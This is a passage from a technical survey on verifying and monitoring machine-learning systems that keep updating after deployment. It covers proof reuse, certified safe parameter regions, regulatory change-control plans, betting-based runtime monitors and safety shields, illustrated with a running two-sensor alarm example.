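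The time per update also varies widely around the average of 0.43 seconds. A version inside the intervals takes almost no time to approve, while one outside them requires a new calculation of about 3.9 seconds. From these figures, each set of intervals appears to have lasted about nine updates. Wei and Liu propose calculating the next set in the background while the current one still applies. Wider intervals would last longer but give looser bounds, and a network that learns faster leaves its intervals sooner.

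The verifier's proofs covered about 94% of inputs without any reuse and 93% with regions and weight intervals, so in both cases the owners would know nothing definite about the rest. On an image classifier, the same two techniques reduced the time from 75 seconds to 8.

### Reusing the case splits

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, stores the way the earlier proof divided the problem into cases. The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows how this works. Branch and bound needed three calculations to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for x between 0 and 1: one for the whole interval, which gave "unknown", and one for each half. Suppose an update changes the network to

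f(x) = 0.95 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.55).

Checking the whole interval would again return "unknown", so the verifier can skip that step and start with the two halves. The lower bound is 0 on the left half and 0.475 − 0.45 = 0.025 on the right, so two calculations complete the proof.

Old splits can make the new proof slower, but they can't make it wrong, because the two halves cover every input whatever the weights are. If the update had added 0.5 to the original f, one calculation over the whole interval would have been enough, while the stored halves would have needed two. IVAN therefore removes splits that barely improved the bounds last time, and when it needs new ones, it favours the kind that worked well before. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch takes nine calculations, starting from the old splits takes five, and removing a poor split first reduces this to three.

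On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The speedup was greatest for hard proofs, and in the best case the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy proofs sometimes took slightly longer, but this hardly affected the total time.

None of the updates in these tests involved learning. Ugare and colleagues used *quantisation*, which rounds each weight to 16 or 8 bits so that the network runs faster. On a network for handwritten digits, IVAN's speedup over a proof from scratch fell from 4.4 times with 16-bit rounding to 2.0 times with 8-bit rounding. They then changed every weight at random. With 2% changes, IVAN was still faster on all five networks, by factors of 1.3 to 2.0, but with 10% changes it was slower than a proof from scratch on four of them. They argue that even the 2% change is larger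 overall than quantisation or fine-tuning usually causes. That is encouraging for systems that learn in small steps, but they did not test fine-tuning.

For updates that change only the last layer, they also prove a limit within which the old cases are certain to be enough. If we treat the alarm as a single layer, their formula gives an ε of 0.033. This matches the quicker argument because both combine the smallest margin with the largest possible input.

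### Looking for the broken update first

IVAN's successor, Olive (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*), changes the order in which the verifier examines the old cases. It starts with those that came closest to failing in the earlier proof, and favours those that the proof had split most finely, where the bounds are most precise. For the alarm, version A's margin is smallest at (0.8, 0). A verifier that checked that point first would reject version B immediately.

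Olive's evaluation covered 1,445 problems, using networks that had been quantised or *pruned* (had some weights set to zero). Olive was usually much faster than IVAN when the new version broke the specification. When the new version met it, the two tools took about the same time, because a proof has to cover every case, whatever the order. Fast rejection alone is useful for an adaptive learner, since the owners can keep the old version running while they look for a better update.

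The same experiments show that reuse can quickly stop saving time as more of a network changes. On two of the image networks, IVAN and Olive were 1.7 to 3.4 times faster than branch and bound from scratch when pruning removed up to 3% of the weights. At 7% they were 8 to 14 times slower, and at 12% they were 33 to 50 times slower. Yet on smaller networks for handwritten digits, both tools still saved time at 12%. The owners therefore can't rely on a fixed percentage to predict whether reuse will save time, and Zhang and colleagues leave how to measure similarity to future work. Owners with enough processors could avoid the worst delays by running a reused proof and a fresh one in parallel and stopping when either finishes.

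The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Both tools mostly beat α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, which had to start from scratch each time. But α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from graphics chips, and Zhang and colleagues describe a test machine with 60 virtual processors, so it may have run slower than it could have.

### Sharing work between specifications

New data can bring new specifications, for which no earlier proof exists. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduces proof templates, which can help because they generalise proofs of other specifications. A template is a region at a middle layer where the verifier has already proved that every point leads to the right output. A later proof can stop once its bounds at that layer fit inside the template.

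An update changes the layers after the template, so the owners have to prove the template again, but they can then use that one proof for many specifications. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) carried templates over to quantised and pruned networks and verified those networks up to 4.1 times faster. The specifications covered image changes such as rotation, brightening and small patches.

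In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that templates are fundamentally unsuited to some combinations of network, training method and dataset, because the set of units that stay on or off varies too much between proofs. Their tool, FastCert, skips templates when they are unlikely to save time. It was 1.3 times faster on average than an earlier template method.

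*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reuses a different kind of result. When it finds that a combination of units being on or off is impossible, it records that combination as a conflict and skips it in later queries. This is safe if the later query concerns the same network and a narrower set of inputs and outputs, because a combination that is impossible across the whole set is also impossible in any part of it.

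An update can make a conflict false. In the small network above, the second unit is never on for inputs up to 0.4, because it switches on at 0.5. If an update moves that point to 0.35, the unit is on at 0.38. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip the inputs between 0.35 and 0.4 and might approve a network that fails there, which would make the verifier unsound. Reusing conflicts is therefore riskier than reusing case splits, which only waste time when they are outdated.

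Learned conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times faster in tasks such as finding a robustness radius or a sufficient explanation. Both tasks require many queries about one version, so the technique can reduce the work that follows each update, but it doesn't carry anything over from one version to the next.

### Is this fast enough?

Whether a proof can be reused depends on how often the system changes, how much it changes each time, and how large it is. The experiments cover small networks and mostly small changes.

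| Method | Networks | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan | Last layers of a lane-following network | Fine-tuning |
| Wei and Liu | Four layers, 100 units in each hidden layer | Learning at every step |
| IVAN | 300 to 9,508 units | Quantisation and random changes |
| Olive | 512 to 6,756 units | Quantisation and pruning |

At IVAN's average speed-up of 2.4, reuse cuts the time needed to verify 10,000 specifications on a network of this size from 28 hours to about 12. That is still too slow for one machine to keep up with hourly updates, but the owner would need about 12 machines instead of 28. The owner of a valuable system could afford that, provided each update is small enough for the speed-up to last.

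Continuous updates are much harder. Wei and Liu's 0.43-second check is fast enough for a network that updates once a second, but it covers only one specification. Checking 10,000 specifications at that rate would take 72 minutes per update.

The systems with the most time for verification may benefit least from reuse. Scheduled retraining leaves days for a proof, but it often starts from random parameters. A unit in the new network then has no particular connection with the unit in the same position in the old one, so the stored boxes and case splits are of little use. In online learning, each version closely resembles the last but is replaced too soon to leave much time for a proof. Reuse helps most between these extremes, when someone fine-tunes a network every few hours or once a day.

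A faster recheck still takes time for every specification and every update. Wei and Liu's weight intervals avoid most of that work because one proof covers several versions, including some that don't exist yet. For a system that learns continuously, the owners would have to make the intervals wide enough to be useful and keep updates from moving the weights outside them.

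## Can a whole range of future updates be approved in advance?

If the owners prove that all parameter values in a region meet the specification, they need no further proof for updates that stay inside that region. They can complete this proof before any new data arrive.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this idea to build the δ-safe updates they define, which keep average bad behaviour on the old task at or below δ whatever the new data contain. They look for a *safe parameter region*, which they call a locally invariant domain. This is a connected set T of parameter values that contains the current θ and satisfies

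E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where φ scores bad behaviour on an example (x, y) from the old task.

Given such a region, any update rule can be made δ-safe by adding a projection step, which replaces any proposed version outside T with the nearest version inside it. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data supplied by an attacker. Small changes can't add up to a violation, because T stays fixed across updates.

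Suppose the alarm's constant stays at −1.5 and updates can change only its two weights, w₁ and w₂. If w₂ is not negative, the lowest score under the owners' rule is at (0.8, 0), so the rule holds when 0.8w₁ ≥ 1.5. This gives the region w₁ ≥ 1.875, w₂ ≥ 0. Every alarm in this region is safe, but the region leaves out some safe alarms, such as the one with weights (2.5, −0.5). Version A, with weights (2, 1), is inside the region. Projection moves version B from (1.2, 1.8), which is outside, to (1.875, 1.8).

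The projected alarm scores 0.32 at (0.3, 0.7), so it catches the incident that version A missed. It also scores 0.35 at (0.7, 0.3), so the false alarm remains. No linear alarm can correct both mistakes within the rule, because (0.7, 0.3) lies inside the triangle with corners (0.3, 0.7), (0.8, 0) and (0.8, 1), and a linear alarm that sounds at all three corners must sound there too. Version B corrected both only by breaking the rule, so the owners would need a more flexible model to do it safely.

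### Searching for a large region

A region that contains only the current version is safe but allows no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one they can certify. Because searching over every possible shape is intractable, they mostly use boxes, which give each parameter a lowest and highest value. Projection then only requires clipping each parameter to its interval.

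To check a box, they use bound propagation with the input fixed and the parameters varying:

1. Take a test case and calculate the range of scores that each class could receive from any version in the box.
2. Assume the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others. Count the case as correct only if the correct class still wins.
3. Repeat this for every test case. The share counted as correct is a minimum accuracy on those cases for every version in the box.

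This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. To find a large box, they combine its size and the accuracy limit into one expression,

size(α) + κ · (δ − worst-case average of φ over the box),

where α contains the interval limits and κ ≥ 0 is a penalty for exceeding δ. The search alternates between changing α to increase the expression and adjusting κ, which rises when the box breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. This is a *primal-dual* method.

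In the alarm example, the search has to balance how far w₁ can fall against how far the constant can fall, if the constant can now change too. Suppose a box lets w₁ fall by up to a and the constant by up to b. The lowest score under the rule then falls by 0.8a + b, which can't exceed version A's margin of 0.1. If size means log a + log b, the largest box has a = 0.0625 and b = 0.05, with κ = 20. But the next batch of data might require lowering w₁ by 0.1, which this box would block and a smaller box with a = 0.1 and b = 0.02 would allow.

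Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same problem in networks. In one search, the boxes were still growing after 1,000 steps, but those that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. The search seemed to give wide intervals to weights that hardly affected the output and very narrow ones to weights needed for the next task. Their method therefore saves several boxes during the search. When an update arrives, the system can use the box closest to the proposed version or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

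Interval bounds get looser with depth, so the search also tends to let early layers change very little. In a deep network, the early layers may be practically frozen, leaving most of the learning to the last layers.

### How many test cases the certificate needs

The region for the owners' rule needs no test data, because the proof covers every possible reading. A limit on average error does need data, since nobody knows the true distribution of cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For errors scored as 0 or 1 and N independent test cases, it gives a margin of

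√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case error over the box must therefore be no more than 6.1% on the test cases. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to 0.012.

One margin can cover every version in a region, even though there are infinitely many. For each test case, let g be the worst value of φ that any version in the region could produce. If the owners fixed the region before drawing the cases, g is a fixed function, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. The average φ of every version in the region is at least as good as the average of g.

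This argument fails if the owners use the same cases to choose the region, because g then depends on the cases. Suppose an alarm uses only its first sensor, and the owners lower that sensor's weight as far as they can without missing any of 19 recorded incidents. Every alarm in the region catches all 19. But the next incident has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a weaker reading than all 19, so the least sensitive alarm in the region will miss 5% of incidents on average. A network has far more parameters to fit to the test cases, so the gap between its miss rates on test cases and new cases could be much larger.

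Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the evaluation cases should be held out of training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the first version and to calculate its region. If the experiments followed the algorithm exactly, the certified accuracies apply to the training data and may be too high for new cases.

It is safer to choose the region with one set of cases and certify it with another. If certification fails, the owners can shrink the region and try again with fresh cases. Alternatively, they can use a wider margin from the start to allow for several attempts. Certifying 20 saved boxes with the same 1,000 cases, at 95% confidence for all of them together, raises the margin from 0.039 for a single box to 0.055.

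### Adding one task after another

To protect a second task after the system learns it, the owners calculate a region for that task and keep later versions inside the intersection of the two regions. They no longer need the first task's data, because the guarantee for that task requires only its region.

Adding a rule can shrink the intersection of permitted weights but never enlarge it. Suppose the constant is again fixed and the owners of the projected alarm add a rule that it must sound whenever x₂ ≥ 0.9. This requires w₂ ≥ 1.667, which the current weight of 1.8 satisfies. Every later version must then have w₁ ≥ 1.875 and w₂ ≥ 1.667, so it scores at least 0.27 at (0.5, 0.5) and sounds there. If that reading is later found to be harmless, no permitted update can stop the false alarm.

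Owners who keep some data from earlier tasks can calculate a new region around the current version, which may leave more room for updates than the intersection does. But they have to store the data, and they need a large margin if the sample is small.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into five pairs, each with one odd and one even digit. A small network learned the pairs one after another, in three versions of the problem:

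- In the *task* version, the network is told which pair a digit belongs to.
- In the *domain* version, it only has to say whether the digit is odd or even.
- In the *class* version, it has to choose among all the digits seen so far.

All the continual-learning methods did well on the task version. On the other two versions, average accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew. The safe-region method was competitive with the usual methods and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Adding a store of 15,000 old examples improved it, and on the class version it then outperformed A-GEM, a standard method that also reuses old data.

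The constraint can prevent much of the new learning. In a separate test of the class version, accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 20% with an ordinary region. Freezing the parameters that mattered most to the first pair raised it to about 39% at best. With a small sample of the second pair in advance, the researchers could leave room for the parameters it would need to change, and accuracy reached 73%, though results varied widely between runs. The method therefore works much better when the owners know roughly what the system will have to learn next.

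The CIFAR-10 experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles and a larger network, ResNet18. The whole network learned the first task, but later updates changed only its final linear layer. (An appendix instead describes a small multilayer classifier on top of the ResNet.) In the domain version, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, although the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved in practice. The class version was extremely hard for every method. These results don't show that the method can protect a ResNet whose earlier layers keep learning.

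The language experiments have the same limitation, because the updates changed only a linear classifier. The researchers trained this classifier to detect hate speech from the fixed outputs of commercial language models, then updated it on five other datasets. The regions guaranteed substantial accuracy on the original data, sometimes with a small loss on the new data.

An earlier method, InterContiNet, also keeps parameters inside intervals. It starts with large intervals that may be unsafe and shrinks them until they meet an accuracy threshold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the intervals tended to collapse, leaving the network little room to learn, and that the method makes no correction for a finite sample. It was also slower, taking 70 seconds to learn two pairs of digits, compared with 43 seconds for the newer method and 16 seconds for ordinary training.

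### Safe regions for agents that act

*SafeAdapt* applies the same method to agents that choose actions. It lists every state in which some action is dangerous and requires the agent's preferred action to be safe in each one.

To search for a region, they need a smooth measure of safety, so they add up the probabilities that the agent gives to the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(k + 1), so the preferred action must be safe. With three safe actions, for example, a total above 75% is enough.

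One experiment used Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes. The agent learned one lake and then a second with the holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method, penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them.

| Update method | Safe on first lake | Reaches goal on first lake | Reaches goal on second lake |
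|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| *SafeAdapt* | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Here the guarantee prevented no useful learning on the second lake. On larger grids, the agent stayed safe on the first lake but did slightly worse on the second when the grid reached eight by eight. The guarantee needs no sampling margin because the researchers can list every dangerous state, which also limits it to problems with a finite number of states. It does not ensure that the region contains an agent that performs well. It covers only the first lake, so the agent might still fall through a hole in the second.

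### Protecting proofs during retraining

In Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, the aim is to preserve specifications that cover whole regions of inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu. Like Cheng and Yan, they store a range for every unit from the original proof. They then use these ranges to guide retraining:

1. Generate a few inputs covered by each specification, let the old network label them, and add them to the new training data.
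2. During training, penalise the network when its units leave their stored ranges on inputs that a specification covers.
3. After each round, check the stored proof. If it no longer holds, relax its ranges where possible or adjust the weights until it does.

The method kept all the verified properties on networks for aircraft, handwritten digits, photographs and census data, while ordinary continual learning often lost some. It can also add new units, which receive signals from the old units but send none back, so they don't change what the old units calculate. But a new output class could score higher than the correct one without any change to the old weights, so the proof has to account for new classes.

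Pham and Sun's method can revise the stored ranges as training proceeds, so it doesn't have to stay inside one box fixed in advance. But the owners have to use this training procedure and check the proofs repeatedly. A safe parameter region works with any training procedure, including one run by a customer or a supplier, as long as the owners control the final projection.

### Declaring where behaviour may change

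For a large language model, a useful box around all the weights is currently out of reach. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose declaring in advance which inputs an update may affect, then testing the finished update. Before training, the developer commits to a set of inputs E, such as medical questions. The *leakage* is

P(new decision ≠ old decision | the input is outside E).

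If the alarm's owners declare that an update may change decisions only where x₁ < 0.8, the update from A to B has a leakage of 23% when readings are spread evenly. The projected alarm has no leakage because, like version A, it sounds at every reading with x₁ ≥ 0.8.

The test only compares the two models with each other, so the test cases don't have to be labelled with correct answers. If it finds no changes outside E, 451 cases are enough to certify with 95% confidence that leakage is at most 2%. A test designed only for the 2% limit needs 172 cases.

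Ordinary updates performed badly. Fine-tuning one language model on medical questions changed its answers to 22% of the medical questions and 10% of the others. Processing the same questions in different batches, without any update, changed only 0.7% of the answers. Accuracy outside medicine rose by about one point, so an accuracy test would have missed these changes.

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by also training each update to match the old model's decisions on unlabelled prompts. Many of these updates could then be certified at 5% leakage for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions. No update passed for open-ended chat, where rebatching alone changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses.

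Leakage can also accumulate over a series of updates. The guaranteed limit for the series is the sum of the individual limits, so fifty updates with a limit of 2% each could in principle change every decision outside the declared sets. If the result of one test determines which model the developer trains next, that model depends on the test cases, and the developer then needs fresh cases or a stricter test.

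### Medical devices in the United States

Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer can submit an optional *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. The current guidance for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

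A webinar on the earlier version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), explains the three parts of a plan:

- The *description of modifications* lists specific changes and says whether they will happen automatically.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

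In the webinar's example, a device highlights possible cancers in images. The plan lets the manufacturer make the device faster provided that its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked) don't fall below set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and performs as well as before needs no new submission. The manufacturer would need a new submission to use the device with a different dose of its imaging drug, because the plan didn't include that change.

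The FDA approves a plan for updates in advance, but the manufacturer can test each new version after training it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, in which the FDA allows planned updates only if they can be shown to be safe in advance.

A safe parameter region could still be valuable evidence, particularly for automatic updates, for which the FDA suggests clear boundaries or "guardrails". For the cancer device, the manufacturer would need one region for sensitivity and another for specificity, and would keep updates inside both. Guaranteeing 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence from 1,000 cancer cases would require every version in the sensitivity region to find at least 93.9% of those cancers.

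The certificate alone would not be enough. The 2024 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A region certified on the training data would not meet that recommendation. The FDA also expects each modified device to remain as safe and effective as the original. If the original finds 96% of cancers, a guaranteed minimum of 90% would allow a serious decline. The manufacturer would also have to show that the update is useful, which δ-safety doesn't address.

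The guidance covers devices that learn automatically, but there was little practical experience with them when the FDA issued the 2024 version. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI-enabled devices.

### The EU AI Act

Under the definition in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system may exhibit "adaptiveness" after deployment. The Act addresses two problems with high-risk systems that continue to learn.

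The first is feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect future inputs. Suppose guards respond to every alarm and sometimes prevent the incident. If those cases are then recorded as "quiet", the alarm will learn to ignore the readings that warn of an incident. A safe parameter region limits the damage, since the alarm must still sound whenever x₁ ≥ 0.8. But the region can't correct the records, and outside that range the alarm could get steadily worse. The owners would also need evidence about how they label the data.

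A system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Usama and Qadir note that the Act makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the initial assessment. The technical documentation must describe these changes and the technical measures that keep the system compliant.

A safe region fits this exception well, because it specifies exactly which versions the provider has planned for, and projection keeps the system within them. But the Act also has requirements for areas such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and a certificate about accuracy covers only a small part of these. The Act doesn't state that a mathematical proof is necessary or sufficient. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

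### Aviation

Aviation has mostly postponed the question. Delseny and colleagues call it "reasonable and pragmatic" to leave out systems that learn in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning likewise concentrates on models that no longer change once approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use, and starts with learned AI.

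In principle, a safe parameter region could make a learning system look more like a fixed one, because certifiers would examine the whole region before the first flight. But to bring the Hoeffding margin down to the one-in-a-billion failure rate that certifiers often want, engineers would need about 1.5 billion billion test cases at 95% confidence. Even using the calculation for failure-free tests, they would need about three billion.

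A region proved safe for every input, like the alarm's, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on sampling. It could support a very strong claim, but only about failures that engineers can write down as a rule. Certifiers would also have to check the projection software and the assumptions about the sensors, since an error in either could let an unsafe version through.

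## What can be checked while the system is running?

Runtime verification checks what a system does while people use it, whereas a safe parameter region rules out bad versions before they exist. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor compares signals from the running system with a requirement and produces a verdict that can trigger a warning or a fallback. The test cases come from actual use, so nobody has to guess in advance which inputs will matter.

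The owners of the two-sensor alarm could monitor their rule with one line of code that checks whether the alarm sounded each time x₁ was at least 0.8. The check works for every version because it doesn't use the weights, but it covers only the readings that occur. It would not detect version B's fault at (0.8, 0) until the sensors produced a similar reading and the alarm failed to sound. A proof covers every reading in advance, but only for one version.

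### Betting against a claimed error rate

Tests before release can support only weak claims about a version that lasts a few hundred uses, so the owners may want to keep testing afterwards. Suppose they claim that the alarm is wrong in at most 5% of cases, and they learn the correct answer after each one. They can test the claim by betting against it. In the form used by Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, the bettor multiplies their capital after each labelled case by

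1 + λ(L − τ),

where L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, τ is the claimed limit, and λ is the size of the bet. With τ = 0.05 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the capital by 2.9 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. The capital starts at 1, and the monitor gives a warning when it reaches 20.

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bettor breaks even on average. At lower error rates, the bettor loses on average. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that the capital in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the probability of a false warning never exceeds 5%, however long the test runs.

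If the error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.2 ln 2.9 + 0.8 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.129 per case. At that rate it reaches ln 20 after about 23 labelled cases. The median number of cases needed is also about 23, but the mean is about 27 because some runs take much longer.

Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false warning. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false warnings within a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell changes in a language-model system from changes in the model that grades it. On two datasets without drift, a standard rolling test gave false warnings in 75% and 67% of runs, compared with 3% for a betting test.

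Betting suits an adaptive learner because the model's updates may depend on past data in any way, as long as the chance of an error in each case is at most 5% given everything before it. Errors that come in bursts can violate this condition even if they are rare overall. Three errors in a row multiply the capital by 24.4, which is enough to trigger a warning if they occur at the start of the test.

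The size of the bet determines which increases in the error rate the test can detect. With λ = 2, the capital tends to shrink unless the error rate is above about 9%, so the test may never detect a rise from 5% to 8%. With a smaller bet, the test would detect that rise, but slowly. Cao handles an unknown error rate by spreading the capital over many bet sizes.

A long good record also delays detection. After 100 correct answers, the capital is below 0.00003, and a jump to a 20% error rate would then take about 105 cases to detect. One remedy is to reset the capital to 1 before a bet whenever it is below 1. This weakens the lifetime guarantee, so that with a warning threshold of A, the average time to a false warning is at least A cases. With a threshold of 10,000, detecting a 20% error rate would take about 72 cases.

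An earlier method, from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warns only when the average error since deployment is significantly higher than the error measured beforehand plus a tolerance. It therefore ignores harmless changes in the data, but the average can be slow to rise. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 200 cases to reach 5%.

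### Late and missing labels

All these tests count labelled cases, but labels can arrive late or never, and an intervention can change the outcome that would have provided the label (*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, 2026). In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector with immediate labels reacted soon after performance fell. When labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it gave no warning before the simulation ended.

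The model's own output can also determine which labels arrive, as it does if guards investigate only when the alarm sounds. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this case separately. The owners could instead investigate a random sample of all readings and bet only on those.

Suppose the owners can label only one case in a hundred. Cao proves that if they choose when to request labels using only past requests and labels, the worst-case delay includes a wait of roughly 100 cases on top of the time needed to gather evidence. A monitor can avoid this wait by requesting more labels when the inputs change. A change in the inputs should not trigger the warning by itself, because it may be harmless. In Cao's income data, the model's error was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington, DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota, although the inputs in the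 last two places differed from California's by similar amounts. The drawback of requesting labels this way is that a harmless change can make the monitor request almost every label.

Using a second model to supply most of the labels can also reduce the number of true labels needed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine one true label per step with 15 synthetic ones, using the true labels to correct the bias in the synthetic ones. The limit on false warnings holds however poor the synthetic labels are. In an image test, the error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method gave a warning at about step 760, a modest improvement on step 800 for true labels alone. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false warning.

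The owners can estimate accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities when they have no true labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates typically overstate performance when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

### Tests for models that adapt

Test-time adaptation usually has to work without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) introduced a test that did not account for updates to the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a sequence of model versions. Its monitor measures how often the current version is uncertain, using a threshold that is reset on old labelled cases after each update. It then subtracts the share of old cases in which the original model was uncertain but right. The result is a lower bound on the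 error rate, provided that uncertain but correct answers don't become much more common in use, which can't be verified without labels.

The condition held in nearly all their experiments. On heavily corrupted images, the monitor gave a warning within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison, and it gave none on unchanged images. It also detected a model that had begun giving the same answer to every input. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal, so the researchers had to use a different one.

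A monitor can also test whether the data have changed by betting against exchangeability. A *conformal test martingale* does this using the rank of each new case's score among the earlier ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the old cases to allow for mild changes in the inputs, so that it warns only of changes it can't adjust for. A second test, on the inputs alone, helps to identify the cause.

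On three datasets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH gave a warning after an average of 116 to 190 cases. A test that tracked how often prediction sets missed the correct answer took 537 to 803. The prediction model stayed fixed throughout. A later correction to the theorem added the assumption that the order of past cases carries no extra information about the next one. A learner whose outputs influence its later data could break this assumption, because the order of its examples can affect what it learns and therefore what data it receives next.

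Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal test inside a learning loop to control the updates of a small model that corrected forecasts. All 135 runs on real data without tampering produced warnings, although the textbook guarantee would allow about seven. The test's code worked properly on artificial exchangeable scores, giving a warning in at most one of 60 runs. But when the whole system ran on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs produced warnings, because the learning loop had made the scores non-exchangeable. A test that bets on the error rate doesn't need exchangeability, so it is safer for an adaptive learner when labels are available.

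### Shields and backup controllers

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes two designs that stop bad outputs, which a monitor that only gives warnings doesn't do. In a *simplex* design, a verified backup controller takes over when the main controller's action would be unsafe. A *shield* overrides individual commands.

The owners of the two-sensor alarm could add a shield that sounds the alarm whenever x₁ ≥ 0.8, whatever the learner outputs. Version B could then keep both of its corrections, at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), without breaking the rule. No single linear alarm can satisfy both corrections and the rule, but version B and the shield together are not linear.

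Shielding a physical system is harder because the effects of a command continue after it ends, as they did in NASA's F-15 simulation. A shield therefore has to look ahead. Suppose a learner drives a car toward a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. The learner can accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, the shield makes this calculation:

1. Assume the learner accelerates as hard as possible until the next decision. The car travels 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 metres per second.
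2. Calculate the backup's stopping distance from that speed, which is 10.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 10.4 metres.
3. Let the learner drive if the obstacle is more than 11.42 metres away. Otherwise, brake.

The shield lets the learner drive only if the car will still have room to stop at the next decision, so whenever the shield brakes, the previous decision has left enough room. By induction, the car never hits the obstacle. The argument doesn't involve the learner's parameters, so it covers every future version, including one trained on poisoned data.

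However, it does depend on assumptions about the car and its surroundings:

- The car starts with enough room to stop.
- The sensors measure distance and speed correctly, and the obstacle doesn't move toward the car.
- The brakes always achieve 5 m/s².
- The shield finishes each calculation on time, and no update can alter the shield or the acceleration limit.

Drift can break these assumptions. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 17.3 metres to stop from 10.2 m/s. The designers could plan for wet roads from the start, but the shield would then take over at about 18.4 metres even on dry roads.

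The owners can also monitor the assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies monitors that test whether observations still fit an assumed probabilistic model, while keeping the chance of ever giving a false warning within a fixed limit. An observation that is impossible under the model, such as a deceleration of only 3 m/s² under full braking, triggers a warning at once. The warning would be more useful during a routine stop than in an emergency.

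Some shields act only in regions where an earlier analysis found that the learner might be unsafe. That analysis covers only one version of the learner, so the owners have to repeat it after an update. A shield that acts everywhere doesn't require this repeated analysis.

### Checking a learned safety certificate

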